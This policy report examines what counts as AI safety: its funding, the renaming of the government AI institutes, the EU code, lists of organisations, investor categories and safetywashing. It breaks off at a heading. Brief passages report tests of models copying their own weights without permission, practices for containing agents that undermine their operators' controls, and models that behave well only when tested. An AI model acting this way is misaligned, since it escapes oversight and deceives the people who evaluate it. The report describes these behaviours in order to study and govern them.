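Estimates of how much money goes into AI safety depend heavily on what is counted. The field has no agreed total, but three grant programmes announced in 2025, worth about $70 million together, give a sense of scale. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to give about $40 million for technical safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners started a £15 million (about $20 million) fund for alignment research. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic organisation, announced $10 million.

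In the same year SSI raised $2 billion. Anthropic announced two large rounds, of $3.5 billion in March and $13 billion in September.

| What counts as AI safety funding in 2025 | Total | Share from the three grant programmes |
|---|---|---|
| The three grant programmes | $70 million | 100% |
| The same, plus SSI's round | $2,070 million | 3.4% |
| The same, plus Anthropic's two rounds | $18,570 million | 0.4% |

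Including both companies makes the total about 265 times as large. The $70 million figure is certainly too low, because it leaves out many smaller grants, the running costs of government institutes and research that labs pay for themselves. But even if the true figure were $700 million, the two companies' funding rounds would still make up more than 96% of the combined total.

Much of the money in the largest total goes to making models more capable and running them for customers, not to safety work. A reader told that AI safety received $18.6 billion in 2025 might conclude that the field was well funded, even while a university group studying deception in models was still looking for $200,000.

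Leaving the companies out altogether is also misleading. If Anthropic spent a hypothetical 5% of the money from its two rounds on safety research, that would be $825 million, almost 12 times the three grant programmes combined. Even 1% would be $165 million. A useful total would therefore include only what each lab spends on safety projects, which requires the labs to publish that figure and explain what it covers. For SSI, the share could be anything from almost nothing to the full $2 billion, depending on what one counts as safety research, because the company does not separate it from its other research.

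## How governments have drawn the line between safety and security

Governments also label AI work through the names of institutes and the titles of legal documents. Britain and the United States each opened an institute with "safety" in its name to test advanced models, and both dropped the word in 2025. The same year, the European Union used both "safety" and "security" in the title of a rulebook for developers.

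### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study all the risks of AI, from bias and misinformation to people losing control of it. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

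Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the exclusion of bias a significant departure from the original mandate. Both accounts may be right, because an institute with a broad mandate can spend most of its time on a narrow part of it. But a future director who wanted to study bias would now have to argue against the government's stated policy.

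All the government's examples involve a person misusing AI. Kyle (2025) repeated them in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The examples also omit misaligned models, which can do harm without anyone misusing them. But in a written statement on the same day as the letter, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, Kyle said that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

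The institute's later work supports this. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power and its own weights. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model at the time had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put success on self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023. Its fund for alignment research grew from an initial £15 million to £27 million by February 2026. The institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers loss of control.

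The institute therefore continued its research on loss of control after the name change. It is harder to tell whether that research now gets a smaller share of staff and money than it would have without the criminal misuse team.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute was part of NIST, the US standards agency. In 2024 its work covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The US Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST, based the institute's strategy on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

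US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The old institute had no power to limit them, because it tested developers' models under voluntary agreements.

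The statement gives CAISI these tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security
- compare American AI with that of adversaries, and follow the spread of foreign systems
- look for security flaws, foreign influence and hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems
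- develop tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help it dominate international AI standards

The first two tasks continue the institute's earlier work, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its main role was largely unchanged. The list of risks no longer includes individual rights or public safety, and international competition has become a large part of the institute's job.

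Two phrases in CAISI's remit affect work on misalignment. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test poses a risk that is very hard to demonstrate. The remit also mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, though an American model could learn to deceive people too.

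The center has gone further than this wording suggests. In autumn 2026 it worked with two security agencies to develop ten voluntary practices for developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices concern AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls during training or testing, a problem many safety researchers would consider part of their field. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government.

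NIST has had to separate safety from security again in its general guidance on incidents, without using those names. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The bank's chatbot that promises false refunds would belong in the second part, because nobody has broken into it.

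NIST also kept bias on its agenda. About a year after CAISI got its name, the agency renamed its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of the consortium's six task groups deals with the bias and limitations of generative tools. It adds that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so the task group's existence is only weak evidence of work on bias.

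### The critics and the reply

Carvao (2025) argued that the American change was a move away from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public, towards speed and global competition. The AI Now Institute, which researches the power of technology companies, saw the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI. It warned that frontier models have security weaknesses, so using them for national security could make a country less safe.

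MacKenzie, however, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the American change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. A stronger argument is that the new name protected the technical work, because Lutnick associated the old standards with censorship, and an institute that kept "safety" in its name might have lost its budget or closed. Nobody can test this, but the center kept its voluntary agreements and evaluations, and later took on the work on uncontrolled agents.

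The two sides are partly arguing about different people. The British institute now treats victims of chatbot-assisted fraud as a central concern. It doesn't give that priority to a woman rejected by biased recruitment software, and CAISI's remit doesn't mention her at all. She may still have rights under discrimination law, but the government's best-equipped AI testers won't be looking for the bias, and research on models that escape control can advance without helping her.

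The security label may also weaken the testers' independence, because the officials who now work most closely with them have other interests in AI. Defence and intelligence agencies want to use the models, and governments want their own industries to win. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials of the American center would move to the White House, closer to the administration's decisions on AI. The move could give their warnings more influence, or make it harder to publish an unwelcome result about an American company.

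### "Super Intelligence"

By then the American center had a third name, because President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the words "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, replaces them with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in websites, reports and other official documents. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its remit in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

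MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The order does not change the legal definition of AI. The *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the NIH, the main US funder of medical research, quotes the statutory definition with "[Super]" in place of "artificial". That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set.

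Software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 therefore counts as Super Intelligence in a federal document. Researchers and AI companies, however, use "superintelligence" for the hypothetical system that Ilya Sutskever's company promises to make safe, and that most worries many people who use "AI safety" in its narrow sense. If an agency publishes a report on the risks of Super Intelligence, a reader can't tell from the title whether it is about human extinction or faulty spam filters. The ambiguity could also affect legislation. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which would include spam filters under the order's definition.

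The order did not change what any legal category covers. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order changes no statute, puts no duties on companies and has no penalties. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, but does not say whether the proposal will be public. Only Congress could adopt the proposal. A narrower definition could then take ordinary software out of laws that now apply to AI.

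The voluntary commitments that six companies signed on the same day deal more with safety. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, this White House agreement includes controls to monitor the "alignment" of models and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The government's testing institute had dropped "safety" from its name more than a year earlier.

### The EU's Safety and Security chapter

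The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A bank that rents such a model has no duties under the chapter.

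Signatories must assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

An early draft, from November 2024, also named large-scale discrimination. The final version leaves it off the list, although signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The European drafters gave bias less prominence, as the British government did, but kept loss of control as a central risk.

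Before a model goes on sale, its developer must write a framework that sets out how it will measure each risk and how much risk it will accept. The developer must then test the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. It sends the results and its reasoning to the EU's AI Office in a model report. After release, it must keep watching for problems and report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death.

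The chapter also separates safety from security more clearly than most product pages. Safety measures change what a model does or what users can get from it, for example by filtering its training data, training it to refuse requests or monitoring its answers. Security measures stop anyone from stealing the weights, and they must account for a model that tries to copy itself out of the company.

The main weakness is that each developer sets its own limit for acceptable risk, much as a company sets the policy that AI TRiSM tools enforce. But the developer has to defend that limit to a regulator. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine a developer from August 2026, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

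Elon Musk's company xAI signed this chapter but rejected the rest of the code, and Meta signed none of it. Six months later, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images. These fall under none of the four named risks, and the EU dealt with them through its separate ban.

### Whether companies and funders changed their wording

There is little sign that vendors followed the British or American institutes in replacing "safety" with "security". Many already sold products labelled "security", and some moved towards "safety" instead. Gartner's 2025 guide to AI TRiSM, the first to include safety in the definition, came out four days after Kyle's announcement. Alice, the former moderation company, describes itself using both words. The name of the British institute's research fund, the Alignment Project, includes neither word.

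"Super Intelligence" has had a more visible effect, mostly on people who depend on the federal government. When someone on X asked Musk whether his AI business, by then called SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, he said it would. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* described the renaming as more about politics and branding than technology. Arnold & Porter advise companies to choose their words carefully in proposals to federal agencies, because the order says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

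A vendor that also sells to California will need the old terms too, because Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns of a similar gap between federal wording and the wording of international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. A vendor of governance software could therefore have to list one rule under two names.

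The NIH now directs questions about the policy to an Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer. The Department of Energy announced research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but Giella found that half of the 12 projects listed under its Office of Science still had "AI" in their names.

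## Who counts as AI safety in the lists of researchers, funders and investors

Several groups keep lists of AI safety organisations, and each has had to decide which organisations count. Newcomers use these lists to find employers, and investors use similar ones to find companies to back. An organisation that meets one list's criteria can be missing from another.

### Maps and head counts

AISafety.com has a map of the field that many researchers use. Its makers launched it in 2023 as the Map of AI Existential Safety and later redesigned it under a shorter name, as they explain in *Map of AI Safety v2*. The map sorts organisations and projects into 16 categories, including governance, funding and podcasts.

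The rules for an earlier version, set out in *AI Safety World*, required every entry to aim to reduce existential risk from AI, to be active, and to have produced at least one output towards that goal, such as a research paper. A company that sells chatbot filters to banks would not qualify, however much harm the filters prevented, because its goal is not to reduce existential risk.

The current map does not seem to apply this rule strictly, because its capabilities research category included xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in March 2026. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) appear under both capabilities research and empirical safety research. A place on the map seems to mean that an organisation matters to people who worry about existential risk, whether or not it reduces that risk.

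*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post by Stephen McAleese, counts people as well as organisations. It estimates that about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese included organisations that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contributed significantly to it. He searched for them with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

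McAleese counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, so he seems to have included only part of each frontier lab. He counts very few people at commercial security firms. The five organisations he classes as "AI security", one of which is a non-profit, have 21 of the 645 people in his technical table.

Readers of the post found both undercounts and overcounts. One reported that his research centre had about 18 technical safety staff, where McAleese had listed 10. Another thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for his institute worked on relevant topics. The first reader also objected that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so a university researcher who studies robustness full-time but doesn't use the label would be missing. McAleese agreed that the post used an estimate of staff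 at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field.

AI Watch, a website that tracks people and organisations in AI safety, openly has no firm criteria for inclusion. Its author generally looks for people who have published something new on AI safety, risk or alignment. This approach could include an independent blogger but leave out an engineer who has spent five years securing models at a bank.

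### What investors call AI assurance

Juniper Ventures, an investment firm in San Francisco, uses the category "AI assurance technology". Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, take their definition from a report Juniper published: software, hardware and services that help organisations "better manage risks from AI". They divide the category into five areas of their own:

- alignment, such as ways to prevent failures when several AI systems interact
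- security, such as tamper-proof enclosures for chips and firewalls that check a model's inputs and outputs
- auditing, including bias tests and tools that examine a model's internal workings
- risk management, including compliance templates and software that monitors models in use
- digital authentication, including watermarks, identity numbers for AI agents and moderation of AI-generated content

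This covers nearly every commercial product described so far, from posture management to content filters. It is also wider than the usual meaning of assurance. *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), describes AI assurance as the means to "measure, evaluate, and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". That includes an auditor's tests of a bank's chatbot but not a steel box around a chip, which makes theft harder without showing whether the chatbot is trustworthy.

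Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also include technologies that don't exist yet, which helps explain why Juniper's market forecast is so large. It has the market growing from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is about 17 times what Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI that year.

Juniper's label seems to vary with its audience. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund and describes the firm as dedicated exclusively to AI assurance. "Assurance" may be the word that industrial companies understand best. On MATS's page *Juniper Ventures*, which is for aspiring safety researchers, founding managing partner Griff Bohm says he has turned to "investing in AI Safety". Another Juniper partner, Esben Kran, founded the safety research organisation Apart Research.

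Of the second fund's first three investments, only Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, addresses misalignment directly. Alien Labs verifies the identities of people and AI agents, and Workshop Labs builds private AI systems for customers with sensitive data.

Another investor, the Safe AI Fund, interprets AI safety even more broadly. Its founder, Ralston, says in *How profits can drive AI safety* that it backs for-profit companies that build "guardrails for our AI future". One of these, Chimera Cybersecurity, uses AI to defend small businesses against digital attacks. Some of those attacks will involve AI and others won't, so only part of Chimera's work protects against AI and would count under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition.

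### A ranking that includes LMArena

New Market Pitch, a company that sells market research, published *AI Safety* in June 2026. The article ranks ten top AI safety start-ups: Anthropic, SSI, LMArena, Braintrust, Goodfire, Noma Security, WitnessAI, Gray Swan, Cinder and Credo AI. Its reasons for including them are funding, technical credibility, customers and a leading position in a category, but not harm prevented.

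LMArena, the oddest entry, ranks AI models by showing people answers from different models and asking which they prefer. New Market Pitch lists it under model evaluation, which is a large part of safety research, but LMArena's connection to safety is weak because its main ranking measures preference. That ranking can help a buyer choose a model, but people may prefer an answer because it is clear, flattering or confidently wrong.

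New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* reports that AI safety companies raised about $439 million in the first five months of 2026, up from $96 million in the same months of 2025. The 2026 total includes $150 million raised by LMArena. Without LMArena, funding would have roughly tripled rather than increased more than 4.5-fold.

The same total must exclude Anthropic, which raised $30 billion in February 2026, according to the June article. So the publisher lists Anthropic first among AI safety start-ups but doesn't count its money as AI safety funding. The exclusion is sensible, since that round was 68 times the size of the total, but a reader who combined the two pages would misjudge how much the ten companies had raised.

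### Six companies, four lists

The table compares how the lists treat six companies. Noma sells security tools, including AI posture management. Credo AI sells a governance platform, and Alice is the moderation company formerly called ActiveFence. Goodfire studies what goes on inside models. Assurance technology is a category of products, so its column shows where each company's work would fit.

| Company | AISafety.com map, March 2026 | McAleese's count, 2025 | Assurance technology, by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways' areas | New Market Pitch's top ten, June 2026 |
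|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noma Security | No | No | Security | Yes |
| Credo AI | No | No | Risk management | Yes |
| Alice | No | No | Authentication, through moderation | No, but discussed in the article |
| Goodfire | Yes | Yes, 29 staff | Auditing | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, 40 staff | Alignment, for part of its research | Yes |
| SSI | Yes | No | Unclear, as it has no product | Yes |

Goodfire is the only company that fits easily in all four. It has customers and investors, and it works on a problem that researchers already considered their own. Its investors include Juniper, according to *Juniper Ventures*, a page in Superscout's investor directory.

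Noma, Credo AI and Alice appear in neither of the researchers' lists, although a bank could easily buy from all three under the name of AI safety. McAleese may not have known about them. When readers asked about other missing organisations, he replied that he had never come across them in his search. SSI may be missing for the same reason, or because it has published so little. He didn't exclude companies for being commercial, since he listed Lakera, a security company that Check Point bought in 2025, with three staff.

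### Intent, risk and work that would happen anyway

A rule based on founders' intentions, like the one for the early map, is quick to apply because most organisations publish their goals. But an organisation can qualify just by writing the right mission statement. SSI qualifies easily, though outsiders have almost no way to tell what its researchers do. A security engineer who protects a frontier model's weights for the salary might not qualify, even if preventing their theft averted a disaster.

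Other lists select work by the type of risk it addresses. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examines research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and defines safe AI development as building systems that are unlikely to pose "large-scale misuse or accident risks". This definition includes a filter that blocks help with biological weapons but not one that blocks swearing. It is harder to apply when the scale of a risk depends on how widely a model is used. A leak from one bank's chatbot is a local accident, but the same fault in a model that a thousand banks use might count as a large-scale one.

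The lists are based on measures such as published papers, staff numbers or money raised. Effect on catastrophic risk would be a better criterion, but nobody can measure it well, because the catastrophes haven't happened and a safeguard might help prevent one without anybody knowing.

The remaining criterion is whether the work would happen anyway. Delaney and colleagues analysed companies' incentives as well as their papers, which is useful to donors because they gain little by paying for research a lab would do for its own profit. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways apply this criterion in their alignment area, which includes techniques that industry has historically neglected. Their examples include mathematical guarantees of safety, simple models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them, and training AI systems not to seek power.

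This criterion counts against much of the commercial market. A bank already wants its chatbot to quote the right loan rate and keep customers' data private, so somebody will sell it software for that. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* urges safety researchers to use commercial markets. A reader of the post pointed out that ordinary companies already do this kind of work, and the reply conceded that reliability and security get "a healthy level" of priority in commercial AI. A start-up in a crowded field can still do the job better or sooner, but it can't take credit for all the harm its product prevents if customers would otherwise have bought a similar one.

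### A test for safetywashing

Safetywashing is the practice of presenting capability work or ordinary product work as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much labs could do this with safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They suspected that many of these benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a lab could train a larger model, see its safety score rise and announce progress on safety without having done any safety research.

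They first collected many language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of those scores that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. This combination gave each model a single capability score. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

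The measure they used, Spearman's rank correlation, runs from −1 to 1. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five hypothetical models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability. If they rank 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5 on a truthfulness test, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The test gives almost the same order as capability. If they rank 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 on a bias test, the squared differences add up to 26 and ρ is −0.3, so knowing which model is most capable says little about which is least biased.

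Ren and colleagues found that capability correlated highly with scores on several well-known benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Scores based on human preferences also rose with capability, including those from Chatbot Arena, the ranking that became LMArena. This makes it harder to defend listing LMArena as a safety company. Scores on tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaks correlated much less with capability. More capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, because they contained more information that could help someone make a weapon.

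They concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on goals they can separate clearly from general capability, and should report how closely scores on each new safety benchmark correlate with general capability. Researchers can use this correlation to calculate whether work would happen anyway. If scores rise whenever models become more capable, competition between labs will probably raise them without a safety grant.

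A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions does less harm, whatever the reason for the improvement. A correlation across existing models also doesn't show what a particular technique does. Researchers might find a training method that makes a model more truthful and leaves its other abilities unchanged, even though the two normally improve together. To test this, they would need to compare the same model with and without the method.

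The correlation also partly reflects which companies build the best models. The richest labs can afford both the most computing power and the most safety training, so benchmark scores could rise with capability even if safety training had produced all of the gains. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is valuable either, since random scores would also have a correlation close to zero. The method is therefore more useful for questioning a claim of progress than for confirming one.

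It can still be adapted to commercial products. Suppose the vendor of a chatbot filter announces that its new version catches 30% more scams. If the filter runs on a language model and the vendor has just switched to a newer one, most of the gain may have come from the company that trained the model. The bank could ask the vendor to run the old filter on the new model. Any remaining difference between the old and new filters would be the vendor's contribution.

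### The dispute over for-profit safety start-ups

People who think catastrophic risk is important disagree about whether safety researchers should start companies. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, argues in an essay that more of them should. It concedes that "markets are terrible at pricing safety", and bases its case on what companies can do that non-profits can't.

Selling a safety method as a product can make it easier to distribute. A researcher who publishes a method depends on developers to read the paper and use it, but a company that builds the method into a product can sell it to customers, and large organisations already know how to handle purchases. BlueDot compares this with card payments, where shops, payment processors and card networks can all stop a fraud before the money leaves the bank. A request to an AI application also passes through several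 companies' software, and each company could add a check. Governments can also require a safeguard more easily once companies can buy it.

BlueDot also points to the money available from investors. It puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025 and notes that one young company raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grant-makers give in a year. It also values revenue as feedback, because a company will find out if nobody wants its product, whereas a non-profit can work on the wrong problem for years if it keeps its donors happy.

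The main objection is that a company learns from revenue what its customers want, and its customers may not be the people at risk. Suppose two alignment researchers start a company to detect deception in AI agents. Their first customer, a bank, likes the product but asks whether it can also catch wrong loan rates and produce a report for the regulator. These requests are reasonable, and the bank will pay for them. After two years, most of the engineers may be working on loan rates and reports, although nobody decided to stop working on deception detection.

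BlueDot acknowledges that many start-ups will drift in this way, but argues that drift is often good because the original mission may have been a poor one. This argument holds when customers can see the problem better than the founders. It is less convincing for misalignment, because a monitor for deception that never raises an alarm looks the same to the bank whether the agents are honest or the monitor is useless. The bank may cancel the contract in either case, and the start-up couldn't tell from the lost sale which was true.

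Advice to founders suggests that safety start-ups face commercial pressure to begin with problems buyers already recognise. A comment under BlueDot's essay recommends entering the market through security, because companies already fear security failures and pay to prevent them. Eric Ho, who heads Goodfire, writes in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that many alignment start-ups will need to begin with short-term safety needs. New Market Pitch similarly praises companies that address failures buyers already understand. As Ho's advice implies, a founder could use this early business to pay for longer-term research, but would have to protect that research whenever a large customer asked for something else.

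BlueDot's historical examples support only part of its argument. Volvo gave away the patent for its three-point seat belt, and WhatsApp brought encrypted messages to billions of people. Both examples show how much good a company with a large market can do. But Volvo sold cars and WhatsApp sold messaging, so neither depended on selling safety to survive. Volvo's customers could also see why they might need a seat belt.

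Critics also worry about companies that begin with safety and end up making AI more powerful, and they usually cite Anthropic. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, a post from Apart Research, proposes three conditions meant to prevent this. A start-up's profits should depend entirely on improving safety, its founders should have the technical knowledge to shape how companies deploy advanced AI, and it should not compete with the labs that build advanced AI. Anthropic fails the last condition, and SSI probably does too. Noma and Credo AI easily meet it, but it is debatable whether their profits depend on improving safety or on satisfying security and compliance departments.

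Who the customer is may matter more than the seller's legal form. Gray Swan, which tests models by attacking them, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform, so its customers want to know how the most capable models fail. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it would become a public benefit corporation and build products, beginning with software to monitor AI agents. If it sells mostly to frontier labs, their questions will stay close to its research on deception, whereas selling mostly to banks will bring the same requests for loan rates and reports.

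Ralston, who makes his living from such investments, accepts that profit alone is unlikely to solve the gravest problems, including existential threats from misaligned systems, and wants public money and international cooperation for those. BlueDot also thinks non-profits should make the longer-term bets. The two sides disagree more about where the next capable founder would do more good than about whether companies can do all of the work. The answer depends partly on what the founder and the engineers they hire would otherwise do, because a start-up adds more people to the field by hiring from advertising than by hiring from a safety non-profit.

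## Whether category labels change markets: evidence from earlier technologies

Most labels for AI products are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but researchers have studied earlier labels in business software, nanotechnology and the dot-com boom. Some of those labels changed what companies built and bought, while others mainly changed how much money a company attracted, regardless of what it did.

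### A year with one Magic Quadrant

In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Pollock and Williams spent about a year following one of Gartner's Magic Quadrants, charts that rate vendors on execution and vision. They interviewed vendors and users, went to industry conferences, and read hundreds of emails from the account of an IT manager they call Sergio. His employer was installing customer-management software from a vendor they call SoftCo, in the chart's lowest quarter.

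Gartner had told SoftCo that it was watching three customers, including Sergio's employer, to see whether SoftCo could complete its projects. SoftCo wanted a better position, and Sergio wanted SoftCo to keep investing in his industry. SoftCo therefore assigned highly competent staff to the project. But Sergio resisted his team's requests to delay the launch, although he knew nobody had tested the software properly. He eventually postponed it, but the system still went live with many faults, and his organisation shut it down within days. He told Gartner's analyst that the project was going really well and didn't mention the faults.

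The analyst had other sources. One customer had told him that its SoftCo project was £2 million over budget before installation began. He also recalled that SoftCo once had ten people writing its product for the industry, when even the smallest American software companies would have had 50 or 60. In the next chart, SoftCo moved up slightly but did not overtake anyone.

Pollock and Williams conclude that the charts partly create the market they describe. Their account shows how this can happen, but not how often, because they studied one sector, largely through one manager's emails, and had no similar market without a chart for comparison. They also found that people used the chart without fully trusting it. Sergio was unsure whether he agreed with Gartner's comments on SoftCo, but he warned the company that IT directors across his sector would have read them.

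AI vendors probably respond to Gartner similarly, since Gartner's methods and the vendors' incentives are much the same. However, customers' reports are weaker evidence about safety than they were about SoftCo. Sergio's organisation knew within days that its system had failed, but a bank may never learn what a deception monitor has missed.

Gartner's reason for rating vendors as well as products may also apply less well to AI. At a conference that one of the researchers attended, a senior analyst said that established software packages had come to offer similar functions, so buyers should give about half the weight to a vendor's vision and ability to execute. AI products have not converged like this. Two tools sold as AI security posture management can do entirely different jobs, so a buyer still needs to examine what each one does.

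### Dividing a market to fit a chart

Gartner sometimes changes a category because its chart is too crowded. *The "Prosthetic" Markets of the Digital Economy*, a 2016 conference paper, reports that Gartner finds a Magic Quadrant works best with 10 to 25 vendors. When its social software chart looked too cluttered, analysts split the category into three, two of which became working markets. *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously* (2012), a researcher's guest post for IIAR, describes the same practice of inventing new names so that vendors fit on the chart.

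This is some of the most direct evidence that an analyst's label can change a market, but it isn't conclusive. The two successful categories may have been becoming separate markets anyway, and Gartner may only have noticed early. The third category shows that a Gartner label is not always enough to establish a market.

Vendors also seem to influence the names Gartner uses. Influencer Relations' *Understanding how analysts’ categories shift* reports that Elizabeth Pontikes, then at the University of Chicago, analysed every electronically produced Magic Quadrant from 1999 onwards. She came away with the impression that Gartner borrows terms from vendors, but she did not measure this.

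The first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms includes 13 vendors, which is within the preferred range. If Gartner later divides that market, the number of vendors that fit on a chart may affect which functions get their own category. A tool that detects misaligned behaviour could become a separate product with its own budget or remain one of many features of a governance platform.

### Vague labels, customers and investors

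*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Pontikes, 2012) found that when software companies gave themselves ambiguous labels, they became less attractive to customers but more attractive to venture capitalists. Pontikes describes customers as "market-takers", who use labels to find and judge products, and venture capitalists as "market-makers", who want to change the market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, venture capitalists help to set a company's strategy, so an unclear label may suggest to them that the company is new and has room to manoeuvre.

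A related study by Pontikes and William Barnett identified 456 market categories and more than 4,000 organisations from software companies' press releases issued between 1990 and 2002, according to Stanford GSB. Loosely defined categories attracted many companies, especially those with money. Barnett attributes this partly to venture capitalists, who prefer such categories and strongly influence the executives of companies they fund.

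Both studies are observational. Companies with unusual products may choose vague labels because no precise one fits, and investors may be responding to the products more than to the labels. Some of the press releases also date from the dot-com boom, when investors were unusually willing to fund unclear ideas.

The difference between customers and investors probably also applies to AI safety. A bank that wants software to limit what its staff type into chatbots can search for "AI usage control" and compare a few products. A search for "AI safety" would return a mixture of filters, scanners and research laboratories. For an investor, the same breadth means a start-up can change products without leaving the category. This may help explain why investors' lists of AI safety companies are so varied, and why vendors often use narrower names on their product pages.

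The pattern may be weaker among the banks and other large companies that buy these tools. Their staff use Gartner's reports and can ask an analyst what a label means, so a vague name may deter them less than it would buyers without that help.

### The nanotechnology label

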